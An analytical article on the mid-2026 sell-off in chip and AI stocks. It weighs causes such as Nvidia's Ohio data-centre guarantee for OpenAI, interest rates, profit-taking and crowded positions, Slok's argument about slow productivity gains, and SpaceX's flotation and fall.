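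The companies most exposed to CXMT did not fall the most. Sandisk lost 14.2% on Tuesday and Kioxia lost more than 18%, though both specialize in flash memory rather than DRAM. Micron, which competes with CXMT in DRAM, lost 8.9%. Worries about Chinese competition may well have added to the selling in Seoul, but the evidence is mostly analysts' opinion.

### Nvidia and the Ohio data centre

On Sunday 26 July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of obligations so that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could lease a huge data centre in Ohio. The project would cost more than $500 billion including the chips, according to *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, was developing the site. OpenAI was unprofitable and had no investment-grade credit rating,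 so lenders would charge SB Energy less if a financially stronger company guaranteed its tenant's obligations. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the plans also included $350 billion of financing for chips.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular. Nvidia would help a customer get a building, and the customer would fill it with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's sales then depend partly on its willingness to take on its customers' risks, and investors who see only the sales may overestimate how much customers could buy without its help. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and have to pay on the guarantee at the same time.

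Nvidia signed a smaller deal on 17 August, with its liability capped at $105 billion. Fortune (2026) emphasized that this was $145 billion less than the figure first reported. Most of the difference may be because the guarantee covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts of a campus planned for 8, measured by the power available to computers. If the original $250 billion was for the whole campus, the same terms would have come to about $133 billion for the first phase, so Nvidia's liability per gigawatt fell by only about a fifth.

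The terms also protect Nvidia. It has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same price and, failing that, try to sell the site before Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays, but may be unable to if it is insolvent.

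Dina's title slightly overstates Nvidia's support. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia says it covers defined portions of the lease and power payments and part of the site's value. The guarantee takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, as the buildings open. In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first phase. Nvidia estimated that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, together with a possible extension in Ohio, could bring it roughly $600 billion of business by 2030. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the charge of circular financing and said that the company was securing sites it could refill with each new generation of its chips. His account fairly describes what Nvidia gains but doesn't settle whether OpenAI will be able to pay.

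The report came just before the worst two days in Seoul, and the World Socialist Web Site listed it among the causes of that week's fall. Of all the proposed causes, though, it fits the losses worst. Nvidia was the company taking on the risk, yet its shares edged up on Tuesday 28 July while the chip index lost 4.49%. Investors could have treated the talks as a sign that OpenAI was short of money, which would be bad for every supplier, but it is hard to see why Sandisk would then fall 14.2% in a day and Nvidia not at all.

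### Interest rates and oil

On 17 July, futures prices implied a 52% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in September, according to ABC News. Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive. They also lower the value of future profits, because investors can earn more from safe bonds while they wait.

A simple formula gives the rough size of the second effect. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate *g*, it pays them all out, and investors require a yearly return of *r*, then

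price = next year's profit ÷ (*r* − *g*)

The chip index traded at 26 times expected profit at the end of June, which implies that *r* − *g* was about 3.85%. If a rate rise permanently added a quarter of a point to the return investors require, *r* − *g* would rise to 4.1% and the price would fall by about 6%. For Micron, at about 8 times expected profit, the same calculation gives a fall of only 2%. The formula is crude, but a single rate rise cannot plausibly account for a 30% fall, and it should have hurt Micron less than most chip shares. Investors had already allowed for some chance of a rise.

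The added borrowing cost is also small. A quarter-point increase in the interest rate on $100 billion of debt adds $250 million a year, which would hardly change a hyperscaler's plans.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that fear of higher interest rates caused the selling. US inflation data were mild in the week of 13 to 17 July, which should have made a rate rise less likely, but the chip index still lost about 10%. Higher rates would have hurt many shares outside the chip industry, yet the Dow was higher on 28 July than at the end of June.

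The conflict with Iran could have affected chip shares through oil prices. Higher oil prices raise inflation, which makes interest rate rises more likely, and they particularly burden South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which import nearly all their oil. Chip shares had earlier jumped on news of the preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran in June. New American strikes on Iran around 12 July may have contributed to the KOSPI's 8.95% fall on Monday 13 July.

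At the end of the month, however, oil prices and chip shares fell together. The two countries paused fighting over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, and oil fell more than 5%, according to headlines linked from Reuters' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing* (2026). Chip shares fell in New York the next day, and the KOSPI crashed the day after. Lee mentions tension in the Middle East as part of the background to the crash. That seems about right, since the tension may have made investors more nervous but had just eased.

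### Profit-taking and crowded positions

Some analysts told ABC News that the sell-off was mainly profit-taking, with investors selling shares to lock in gains. Profit-taking alone explains little, because investors in Micron also had large profits in May and did not all sell then. But gains as large as those in the first half of 2026 can force even optimistic investors to sell.

If a fund had 2% of its money in Sandisk in January and its other shares did not move, Sandisk's 858% gain would have raised the holding to 16% of the fund. Many funds limit how much they can hold in one company, and many managers would not want that much in a memory maker. They would have to sell most of the holding, whatever they thought of AI.

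The losses fit profit-taking, since the shares that had risen most, especially Sandisk's, fell furthest, while Nvidia's held up. However, the biggest winners were mostly memory makers, so investors who thought memory prices were near their peak would have sold the same shares. Intel helps separate the two explanations because it mainly makes processors. Its shares had also risen enormously, and they fell about 9% on 1 July, nearly as much as Micron's. That favours profit-taking, although it is only one company on one day.

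The timing also fits profit-taking. The record withdrawal from US chip funds came in the week to 24 June, just as the index turned. Fund flows are measured, so this explanation is supported by more than analysts' impressions. But the index fell 7.9% on 23 June, and some investors must have withdrawn money because prices had dropped. The flows cannot show whether the withdrawals or the price drop came first.

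The chip index also rose sharply on the last two trading days of June and fell even more sharply on the first two of July. Some fund managers like to hold winning shares when they report to clients at the end of a quarter, and sell them afterwards. That could explain the abrupt turn, but it is a guess.

A position is crowded when many investors hold it for the same reasons and would want to sell at the same time. If they have also borrowed to buy it, a modest fall in price can force them to sell. The evidence for this explanation is better than for most of the others: there were margin calls and leveraged-ETF selling in Seoul, Situational Awareness lost most of its portfolio, and unpopular shares rose in Tokyo during the crash.

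Short-sellers, who bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, may have added to the selling. UBS's advice to buy SK Hynix's ADRs and sell its Seoul shares would have led to some short sales in Korea. But short-sellers eventually have to buy the shares back. Any who did so during the crash would have slowed it, and any who rushed to do so on 31 July would have added to the record rebound. Blaming short-sellers for the fall is speculation without figures for how many shares investors had borrowed on each date.

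### What began the fall and what enlarged it

The rebound helps show whether people sold because they needed cash or because they expected lower profits. Prices tend to recover once people who need cash have finished selling, whereas a fall caused by lower profit expectations tends to last until the outlook improves.

By Thursday 30 July the KOSPI was 17% below Monday's close, but by Friday evening it was only 2.4% below. Nothing that investors learned about Samsung or SK Hynix on Friday could justify such a large rebound. Borrowed money and panic therefore seem to have caused most of that week's loss in Seoul, whatever reasons the first sellers had on Tuesday.

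On 16 July, the day of TSMC's results and K3's release, the US chip index closed about 18% below its record. On 4 August it was about 17% below, judging by SOXX, so it had recovered everything it lost after 16 July. The simplest reading is that TSMC's results, K3's release, the Ohio report and CXMT's debut affected American chip shares only briefly, though they may have done some lasting harm that Microsoft's and Amazon's results then offset.

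The index had lost 17% by the middle of July, when there was less news to explain the fall. A loss of that size does not need a dramatic cause. If analysts' profit forecasts stayed the same, the loss would have lowered the index's price-to-earnings ratio from about 26 to about 22, still above its ten-year average of 19.

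## Could slow productivity gains justify lower AI share prices?

Slow productivity gains could justify lower share prices if investors had been counting on a quick payoff. Delaying AI profits by four and a half years cuts what they are worth today by about a third, even if they eventually arrive in full. It is harder to say whether such a delay was under way. By autumn 2026, companies that sell to data centres were earning far more than a year before, but most other American companies had only modest gains, and productivity was growing at about its usual rate.

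Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of the New York investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned of a delay in a note dated 30 June, eight days after the chip index peaked. The press reported the warning in July, while chip shares were falling.

### Slok's argument

Slok wrote that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" that profit margins will eventually rise in the S&P 493, which is the S&P 500 without the Magnificent Seven. A profit margin is the share of its sales that a company keeps as profit. Many of the potential customers for AI services are ordinary companies, which will keep paying only if AI adds to their profits.

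He saw no sign of that yet. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the Magnificent Seven's margin rose from around 15% to 25%, while the S&P 493's stayed around 10%, according to *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Slok thinks software and technology companies can adopt AI almost at once because they can build it into their own products, but he expects heavily regulated industries and those with a lot of physical equipment to take much longer. A bank or a hospital has to redesign its procedures and settle who may see which data before AI can do much of the work. His list of slow sectors also includes insurance, energy, defence, manufacturing, transport, construction, education and government, so it covers most of the economy. If the productivity gains take "five years rather than five months", he wrote, share prices that assume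 instant profit growth face a "painful repricing". Companies that see no quick return would also slow their AI spending, and he took their recent efforts to economize on tokens as an early warning.

The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains…* describes a chart in the note that shows expected and actual earnings diverging through 2029. Both lines start at 10 in 2026. Apollo labels the values illustrative, so the chart shows what Slok means by a gap but is not evidence of how wide the gap will be.

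"Five months" is probably a figure of speech too. The chip index traded at 26 times expected profit at the end of June, which makes sense only if investors were counting on many years of profits.

### What a delay costs

Slok did not calculate how far prices might fall, but the arithmetic is short. At a discount rate of *r* a year (the return investors require), a profit of *P* that arrives in *t* years is worth *P*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. If every profit arrives *d* years later than planned, each of these values shrinks by the same factor:

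new value = old value ÷ (1 + *r*)^*d*

The percentage loss in value doesn't depend on the size or timing of the individual profits. Five years instead of five months is a delay of 55 months, or 4.58 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that delay divides the present value of the profits by 1.1 to the power of 4.58, or about 1.55, so profits that were worth $100 are now worth about $65, a loss of 35%.

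This assumes that the same profits eventually arrive, that the company's whole value depends on them, and that the discount rate stays the same. The table shows what happens at different discount rates and if only half the value depends on the delayed profits.

| Discount rate | Loss if all the value depends on delayed profits | Loss if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 8% | 30% | 15% |
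| 10% | 35% | 18% |
| 12% | 41% | 20% |
| 15% | 47% | 24% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for most AI stocks. Microsoft had a large software business before the AI boom, and Nvidia and Micron were already making large profits from AI in 2026. The loss is also smaller if investors were more patient than Slok suggests. If they expected the payoff in two years and it takes five, the delay is three years and the loss at a 10% discount rate is at most 25%.

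For the hyperscalers, though, the calculation may understate the loss from a delay. Suppose one of them spends $100 on a data centre today and expects it to bring in cash worth $150, for a gain of $50. If the cash comes 55 months late, it is worth only $97, and the data centre loses $3. A 35% fall in the value of the income wipes out the whole gain because the hyperscaler has already spent the $100. AI processors also age quickly, so the hyperscaler might need to buy new ones by the time the customers arrived.

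A slow payoff hurts chipmakers only if the hyperscalers order less, but in that case chipmakers may lose some sales for good.

Running the formula in reverse gives a rough test of whether expected delays drove July's fall. At 10% a year, the chip index's fall of about 30% to its July low is equivalent to a delay of 45 months, and the 17% loss that remained on 4 August to one of 23 months. If expected delays had been driving prices, investors must have come to expect the AI payoff almost two years sooner within four trading sessions. Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud results were good, but surely not good enough to justify that change. A delay could justify a fall as large as July's, but it doesn't explain well how prices moved.

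### From cash flow to recession

In a second note on 9 July, *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026), Slok described how a slow payoff might affect the wider market. Analysts expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, to more than double over the coming years. Slok thought this might be too optimistic, partly because AI prices were falling and Chinese models were gaining users.

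If the cash came late, the hyperscalers would still have to pay for the data centres they had committed to, and depreciation, the yearly charge for ageing equipment, would still reduce their profits. Slok expected this to push down shares in the Magnificent Seven, and the fall to spread to chips, power, data centres and the wider S&P 500. The hyperscalers would borrow more to cover their spending, which might lead to credit downgrades. He saw a risk that this could end in a recession and a correction in the S&P 500.

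A fall in AI shares spreads to the whole index partly because of their weight in it. Bank of America's "AI Big 10", which adds Broadcom, AMD and Micron to the Magnificent Seven, made up 48% of the S&P 500's value at one point in June, according to 樊 (2026) in *从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493*. If all ten lost 21% and no other share moved, the index would fall 10%, which is a correction.

The July sell-off did not follow this order. It began in chip and memory stocks and barely moved the S&P 500. Most of the Magnificent Seven had peaked before the chip index, which supports Slok's argument, but the group's loss in the first half of the year was too small to call a sell-off.

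The end of October was a better test of the second step because this time the large technology companies disappointed. Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record after its search revenue grew 12%, against a forecast of almost 15%, according to *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You're Big Tech* (Laidley, 2026). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell too, but the rest of the market did not fall with them. Over about a month, Morningstar's index of large growth companies lost almost 7%, while its index of large value companies, whose shares are cheap relative to measures such as profits, gained nearly 6%. The whole American market had lost only about 1% since the start of October.

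The first step has better support. Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative figure since going public, and fell further in the third, as 樊 reported. But the hyperscalers' cloud revenue was growing faster at the time. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative because it was spending so much, whereas Slok had warned that income would arrive late.

Slok did not consider this chain the most likely outcome. On 30 June, the day of his first warning, Apollo published *Torsten Slok's Mid-Year Outlook* (2026), an interview in which he was "quite optimistic" about the rest of the year. He was worrying less about stagflation and more about the economy overheating, and his best guess was that growth would still be strong going into 2027. Companies had already arranged much of the financing for data centres, so he expected building to continue in 2026 almost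 whatever happened, and he thought suppliers of AI infrastructure would most likely keep doing well. He recorded the interview on 8 June, before the sell-off, but he did not withdraw these views in his July note, which describes what would happen if the payoff were slow.

Apollo has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells private-market investments, mainly loans to companies and stakes in businesses that don't trade on an exchange. In the interview, Slok recommended fixed income, such as bonds and loans, over riskier assets such as shares and venture capital. That advice suits a firm that sells loans. But a recession would hurt Apollo's borrowers too, and anyone can check Slok's main claim against company accounts.

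### Have margins risen outside technology?

Net margins for the S&P 500 have risen. They reached 14.8% in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the data company FactSet began tracking them in 2009. For the second quarter, First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) reported 16.9%, up from 12.9% a year earlier. Two companies' paper gains on their investments inflated that figure, but it would have been a record 15.0% without them. Partway through third-quarter reporting, FactSet put that quarter's margin at the second-highest in its series.

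These levels are not comparable with Slok's. If the Magnificent Seven kept 25% of their sales as profit and the other companies in the index kept 10%, the seven would need about a third of all sales to bring the average to 14.8%, but their actual share is well under a fifth. FactSet evidently counts profit more generously, so the changes in its figures are more useful here than the levels.

Profit growth shows more about which companies gained. In the third quarter, profits rose 34.7% at the S&P 493 and 27.0% at the Magnificent Seven, according to 樊. Profits at the S&P 493 had not grown faster since the end of 2022. Unless the group's sales also rose by about a third, its profit margin must have increased. If sales grew 10%, a 10% margin would have become 12.2%. Slok appears to have got what he was waiting for within three months of his note.

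However, much of the growth came from companies in the S&P 493 that sell equipment for AI, including Micron, Broadcom, AMD and Sandisk. LSEG, another data company, expected Micron alone to contribute 5.79 percentage points of the S&P 500's 30.7% profit growth, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). FactSet's growth figures imply that the S&P 493 earned about three-quarters of the index's profits a year earlier, so Micron added 7 or 8 points to the S&P 493's growth. Without Micron, the group grew about 27%, no faster than the Magnificent Seven.

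Much of the growth also came from a few other companies. 정 (2026), in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*, reported that analysts in October expected just ten companies to account for two-thirds of the rise in S&P 500 profits. ExxonMobil and Chevron were among them because the war with Iran had raised oil prices. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look*, wrote that unusual charges in the previous year can also make growth look stronger than it is.

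Outside those ten companies, analysts expected profits to rise about 10%. With inflation near 4% and a growing economy, sales might have risen 7%, which would lift a 10% profit margin to only 10.3%. The final figure was probably better, since the S&P 493's growth came out 7 points above the forecast at the end of September. But the figures don't link the improvement to the use of AI.

Profit margins by sector also suggest a slow broadening. Butters (2026) reports in *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* that margins rose in only five of eleven sectors in the first quarter, led by information technology, where they rose from 25.4% to 29.1%. In the second quarter they rose in seven sectors, led by communication services, but that sector includes Alphabet and its investment gains.

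In his note, Slok treats the S&P 493 and companies "outside the tech sector" as the same group, but his claim holds up much better for the second.

### Productivity across the economy

Output per hour at American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March the bureau had put the average for the current business cycle at 2.2% a year. Productivity grew faster earlier in the AI boom, at an annual rate of 2.7% from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, as Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. If AI were already making the whole economy much more productive, growth should have picked up since then.

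The November headlines gave a higher figure of 3.6%, as in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up the third quarter's pace. For growth over the full year to be 2.1%, the other three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6%. Productivity in manufacturing, which is on Slok's list of slow sectors, grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter.

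Unit labour costs, or pay per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. This was encouraging for profits, because companies keep more of each sale when these costs fall while prices rise. In manufacturing, though, unit labour costs rose 2.7%.

A small effect from AI could easily be hidden in these statistics. In February the Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital together. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate was 0.1 to 0.2 points, according to *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026). The statistics bureau's March revision raised average labour productivity growth by 0.2 points, because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. So the official figures count against a large, rapid boost, but they can't rule out the slow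 build-up that Slok describes.

An effect as small as those forecasts would be a serious problem for AI stocks. The budget office expected AI to raise output by 1% by 2036. In today's American economy, that is a little over $300 billion a year, which AI companies would share with the businesses that use AI, their workers and their customers. The four main hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 alone was about $725 billion. But the hyperscalers sell to the whole world, and both forecasts predate the much stronger models of late 2026, so the real effect may be far larger.

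Slok himself wrote in February that AI might follow a J-curve, but added, "Maybe not." In a J-curve, companies first spend time and money on training and reorganizing, which can hold productivity down, and the gains show up later.

### What happens inside firms

The first stage can be slow and expensive, as it was at Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI to process insurance claims. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School studied the case. Rogelberg reports that Ricoh paid outside consultants about $500,000 and spent $200,000 a month on AI fees, which made the work three times as expensive as doing it by hand. The staff shrank only from 44 to 39. Even if each employee cost $100,000 a year, having five fewer employees would save $500,000 a year, against AI fees of $2.4 million.

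The division's productivity eventually tripled. But at that rate, 39 people can handle about 2.7 times the original workload, so Ricoh needed many more claims to process before it could profit from the gain. This is only one case, but it fits Slok's timetable well.

Time saved with AI can also fail to show up in the accounts. In the Boston Consulting Group's 2026 survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, 42% reported saving eight hours a week by using AI regularly. Most had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not using it for more strategic work. If 42% of all workers saved eight hours out of forty, that would free about 8% of all working hours. If that time were turned into output, even over several years, the gain should be obvious in national statistics. Either people overestimate the time they save or, as The Decoder argues about knowledge work,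 daily business absorbs it because managers can't measure it.

Companies may also have to hire people to make AI work. Rogelberg reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were performing badly, while continuing to use AI inspection cameras in its factories.

Much of the earlier pessimism about company returns came from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 study from MIT's NANDA project. It reported that only 5% of organizations got a meaningful return from generative AI pilot projects. The study relied on interviews with 52 organizations and a survey of 153 managers at conferences, neither of them a random sample, and allowed only about six months for results to appear. The 5% figure was for specialized tools, and it was a share of all the organizations studied, including those that had never tried one. About 20% had run a pilot, so roughly a quarter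 of those that tried succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better. NANDA was itself developing infrastructure for AI agents, which the study recommended as part of the remedy. Because the study describes the tools of early 2025, it has little bearing on what companies could do with AI in late 2026.

### Do buyers' margins have to rise?

AI can save companies money without raising their profit margins much, because competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose an insurer charges $100 for a policy that costs it $90 to provide. AI cuts that cost by $5 but adds $1 in fees, so the policy now costs $86 to provide. If every insurer does the same, competition may push the price down by $4, to $96. The insurer still makes $10, and its margin rises only from 10% to 10.4%. Customers save $4 per policy, and the AI supplier receives $1.

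An insurer that did not use AI would have to match the $96 price with costs of $90, and its profit would fall to $6. Insurers therefore have good reason to keep paying for AI, even though their margins will hardly rise. Margins in the S&P 493 could stay flat even if AI is worth what its users spend on it.

AI suppliers can also earn revenue long before their customers see any benefit. Ricoh had to pay its consultants and AI fees before it saw the improvement, so early adoption can even reduce buyers' margins. Nvidia and Micron earned enormous profits in the years when the S&P 493's margin was flat, so their revenue did not depend on buyers profiting first.

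Slok's warning that companies will slow their AI spending if they see no return still applies, and nobody knows how long they will wait. They did not seem to be slowing it in the third quarter of 2026, judging by the faster growth in cloud revenue that Laidley reported at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Slok's claim that AI valuations rest "entirely" on the S&P 493 is too strong, because consumers, governments, foreign companies and private American businesses also buy AI. So do technology companies, where Slok agrees that adoption is fast.

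Falling token prices complicate Slok's argument further. In both notes he worries that they will leave the hyperscalers with too little revenue, but they also reduce costs for the companies that use AI, which should help those companies' margins rise sooner. The S&P 493 could therefore achieve the wider margins Slok was waiting for while AI companies earned too little to justify their share prices.

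## Can AI succeed while AI stocks lose money?

AI can change the economy even if people who own AI stocks lose money. Competition may pass most of the gains to users, or investors may have paid for more profit than the companies will ever earn. Peter Schiff, an American investor and commentator, argued on Monday 20 July that "AI stocks" were a bubble but AI itself was not, and that "the bubble has likely already popped", according to Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says AI Stock Bubble Has Popped Amid SPCX's Decline*. His example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose shares had fallen 46% from their peak in about five weeks.

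The argument that AI can succeed while AI stocks lose money is sound, and SpaceX's share price illustrates it well. But SpaceX is an unusual company with very few tradable shares, so the fall in its price is weak evidence about Nvidia or Micron.

### Why SpaceX counted as an AI stock

SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. On 2 February 2026 it acquired xAI, Musk's AI developer, which makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X a year earlier. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) described SpaceX's flotation as the first of three very large ones expected from AI companies that year.

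SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives separate results for the three businesses in 2025, in billions of dollars:

| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11.4 | +4.4 | 4.2 |
| AI (data centres, Grok and X) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |

AI brought in only 17% of SpaceX's revenue, and part of that came from X. But AI accounted for 61% of the company's capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Without AI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of $3.8 billion in 2025 instead of a loss of $2.6 billion.

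SpaceX's hopes depended even more on AI. It estimated that the markets it could sell to were worth $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for AI business software. The software figure equals about 70% of American economic output, according to an article quoted in *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). SpaceX also planned to put AI data centres in orbit, starting in 2028 at the earliest.

### The flotation and the fall

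SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion in the largest flotation on record. The price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 June, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $150 and rose as high as $176, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026). Five days later they were 49% above the offer price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026).

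The $225 peak in the table below is Schiff's figure, which fits Rapley's account that the shares peaked at over $200 shortly after the flotation. The two July closing prices are calculated from Benzinga's reports of later trading.

| | Share price | Compared with offer price | Compared with peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | – | −40% |
| 12 June, close | about $161 | +19% | −28% |
| By 17 June | about $201 | +49% | −11% |
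| Peak | $225 | +67% | – |
| 20 July, close | just under $120 | −11% | −47% |
| 28 July, close | about $116 | −14% | −48% |

On 28 July Schiff said the price had fallen 52% from its peak, according to Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says the AI Bubble Has 'a Lot More Air' Left* (2026). That implies a price of about $108, well below the closing price. He may have posted earlier in the day, since the Nasdaq Composite recovered most of its losses before the close.

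By 20 July, investors who had bought at the peak were down 47%, and those who had paid the offer price were down 11%. The company's market value had fallen by about $1.4 trillion, more than the $1 trillion loss that Baystreet.ca reported for chip stocks. But the public could trade only about 639 million shares. Even if investors had bought all of those at the peak, they would have lost about $67 billion in total.

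### How profits can double while shares halve

Suppose a company earns $2 a share and investors pay 60 times that, or $120, because they expect profits to grow tenfold. Profits then double to $4 a share, but growth is slowing, and investors will now pay only 15 times earnings, or $60.

Competition can also reduce the profits themselves. Suppose an AI developer handles 100 million tasks a year, charges $5 for each and spends $2 of that on computing, for a profit of $300 million. A rival offers an equally good model for $2.50 a task, and the developer has to match the price. Even if it then handles four times as many tasks, it makes only 50 cents on each, so its profit falls by a third, to $200 million.

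Cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3 made it a real possibility in July that AI could succeed while AI stocks lost money. Before K3, CEPR's *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) had already noted the growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so its figures may exaggerate the shift to Chinese models.

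Investors in SpaceX had paid for enormous growth. For those who bought at $135 a share to earn 10% a year for ten years, the company would have to be worth about $4.6 trillion in 2036, assuming it paid no dividends and issued no more shares. At 20 times profit, the S&P 500's ratio in June 2026, that would require a yearly profit of about $230 billion, twelve times SpaceX's revenue in 2025. If it made $100 billion, it would be one of the most profitable companies in the world, but at the same ratio its shares would have returned only about 1% a year.

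Mirae Asset forecasts that SK Hynix will make an operating profit on that scale in 2026, roughly $200 billion. But SK Hynix was worth about $1 trillion in July, so SpaceX's investors were paying considerably more for profits that might arrive in ten years than SK Hynix's investors were for profits expected that year. Memory profits may not last, which explains some of the difference. Still, the risk Schiff described applies much more clearly to SpaceX than to a memory maker priced at 6 or 8 times expected profit.

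### Was SpaceX fairly priced?

Steve Eisman, who made a fortune betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thought SpaceX's price was absurd. He told Tully (2026), in *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI*, that SpaceX traded at over 100 times its yearly revenue, compared with 50 times for the software company Palantir. He called Grok "a third-tier product", although AI made up more than 90% of the market SpaceX claimed it could reach.

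Other critics disagreed about what the shares were worth. Whitney Tilson, a former hedge fund manager, called them "nearly 10 times overvalued", which implies a fair price of around $13. Gary Black of the Future Fund said they wouldn't excite him until they fell below $100, which would still be about 68 times revenue.

The best case for SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation rests on the growth of Starlink. The connectivity business more than doubled its operating profit in 2025, to $4.4 billion. If that profit doubled every year until 2029, it would reach about $71 billion, and the valuation would be 25 times that, which is high but not absurd. However, operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.2 billion, an annual rate only slightly above the 2025 total. The business's profit before depreciation and certain other costs grew 29% from a year earlier, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus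 for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), compared with 86% in 2025.

Some enthusiasts argued that SpaceX would outlast an AI crash because it owns rockets, satellites, ground networks and data centres. *AI Bubble or Not…This Company Owns the Future* (SmokingJoe, 2026) summarizes a YouTube video that makes this case. The argument is reasonable, but SpaceX could survive and still be a poor investment at $135, let alone $225. The video also called SpaceX profitable, though the company had lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter.

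Investors in chip companies had a stronger case, because those companies were already making money. Sean Sun, the Thornburg portfolio manager, could be right that chip valuations were not excessive even if Eisman was right about SpaceX.

### What else moved the shares

Only about 5% of SpaceX's shares were available to trade at first, which helped push the price up, according to Invezz's *What happens to SpaceX stock after lockup period ends?* (2026). When so few shares are available, a fairly small number of enthusiastic buyers can set the price used to value the whole company.

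Short-sellers can work against this if they find shares to borrow. By late July they had bet more than $26 billion against SpaceX, according to the research firm S3 Partners. At $116 a share, that is about 224 million shares, or more than a third of those available to trade.

A much larger supply of shares was also about to reach the market. Companies that go public usually bar insiders from selling during a lock-up period, often 180 days. SpaceX arranged to end its lock-up in stages. The first stage allowed insiders to sell up to 911.5 million shares from 6 August, two trading days after the company's first quarterly results, according to Quartz (2026). At $120 each, those shares were worth $109 billion, more than SpaceX had raised by going public.

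Insiders could not have caused July's fall by selling shares that were still locked up, but other investors knew the lock-up would end and could sell before then. SpaceX's shares fell for the seventh trading day in a row on 20 July, the day it announced the date of its results. They rose 7% the next day. Perhaps investors had already allowed for the extra supply, though a single day's rise is weak evidence.

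The fall also reduced the number of shares insiders could sell in the first release. They could have sold another 10% of their holdings if the share price had stayed at least 30% above the offer price, at $175.50 or more, but by late July it was far below that.

SpaceX's share price also depends on rockets and on Musk. The first risk listed in its European prospectus is that its new Starship rocket might fail or be delayed, which would hold back its satellites as well as its orbital data centres. Musk controls about 84% of the votes, and investors were discussing whether SpaceX might buy Tesla, his car company. An investor who didn't want to own part of Tesla could sell SpaceX shares without having changed their mind about AI.

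Most of SpaceX's fall came before the release of Kimi K3, which Schiff blamed for deflating the bubble further. Rapley reported on 13 July, three days before the release, that the shares were already more than 25% below their peak. K3 may still have worsened the last part of the fall, since Grok competes with it directly.

### Did the flotation end the rally?

On 28 July, Schiff wrote that SpaceX's flotation seemed to have marked the peak of the AI bubble. The timing roughly fits. Most of the Magnificent Seven peaked a week or two before the flotation, and the chip index and the KOSPI peaked ten days after it.

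It is unclear whether the flotation caused the peak. Rapley had suggested beforehand that SpaceX's shares be treated as a guide to whether the AI boom would continue. He also saw a risk that giant flotations would bring other shares down by drawing money out of the market.

The SpaceX flotation does not seem to have ended the rally, because chip shares rose when investors paid for their SpaceX shares. The flotation was due to close on 15 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and the chip index jumped about 5.5% that day to a record. Investors also put about $12 billion into US chip funds in the two weeks to 17 June. Some may have sold shares in early June to raise cash, which could have contributed to the falls before the flotation, but the chip index then recovered and kept rising.

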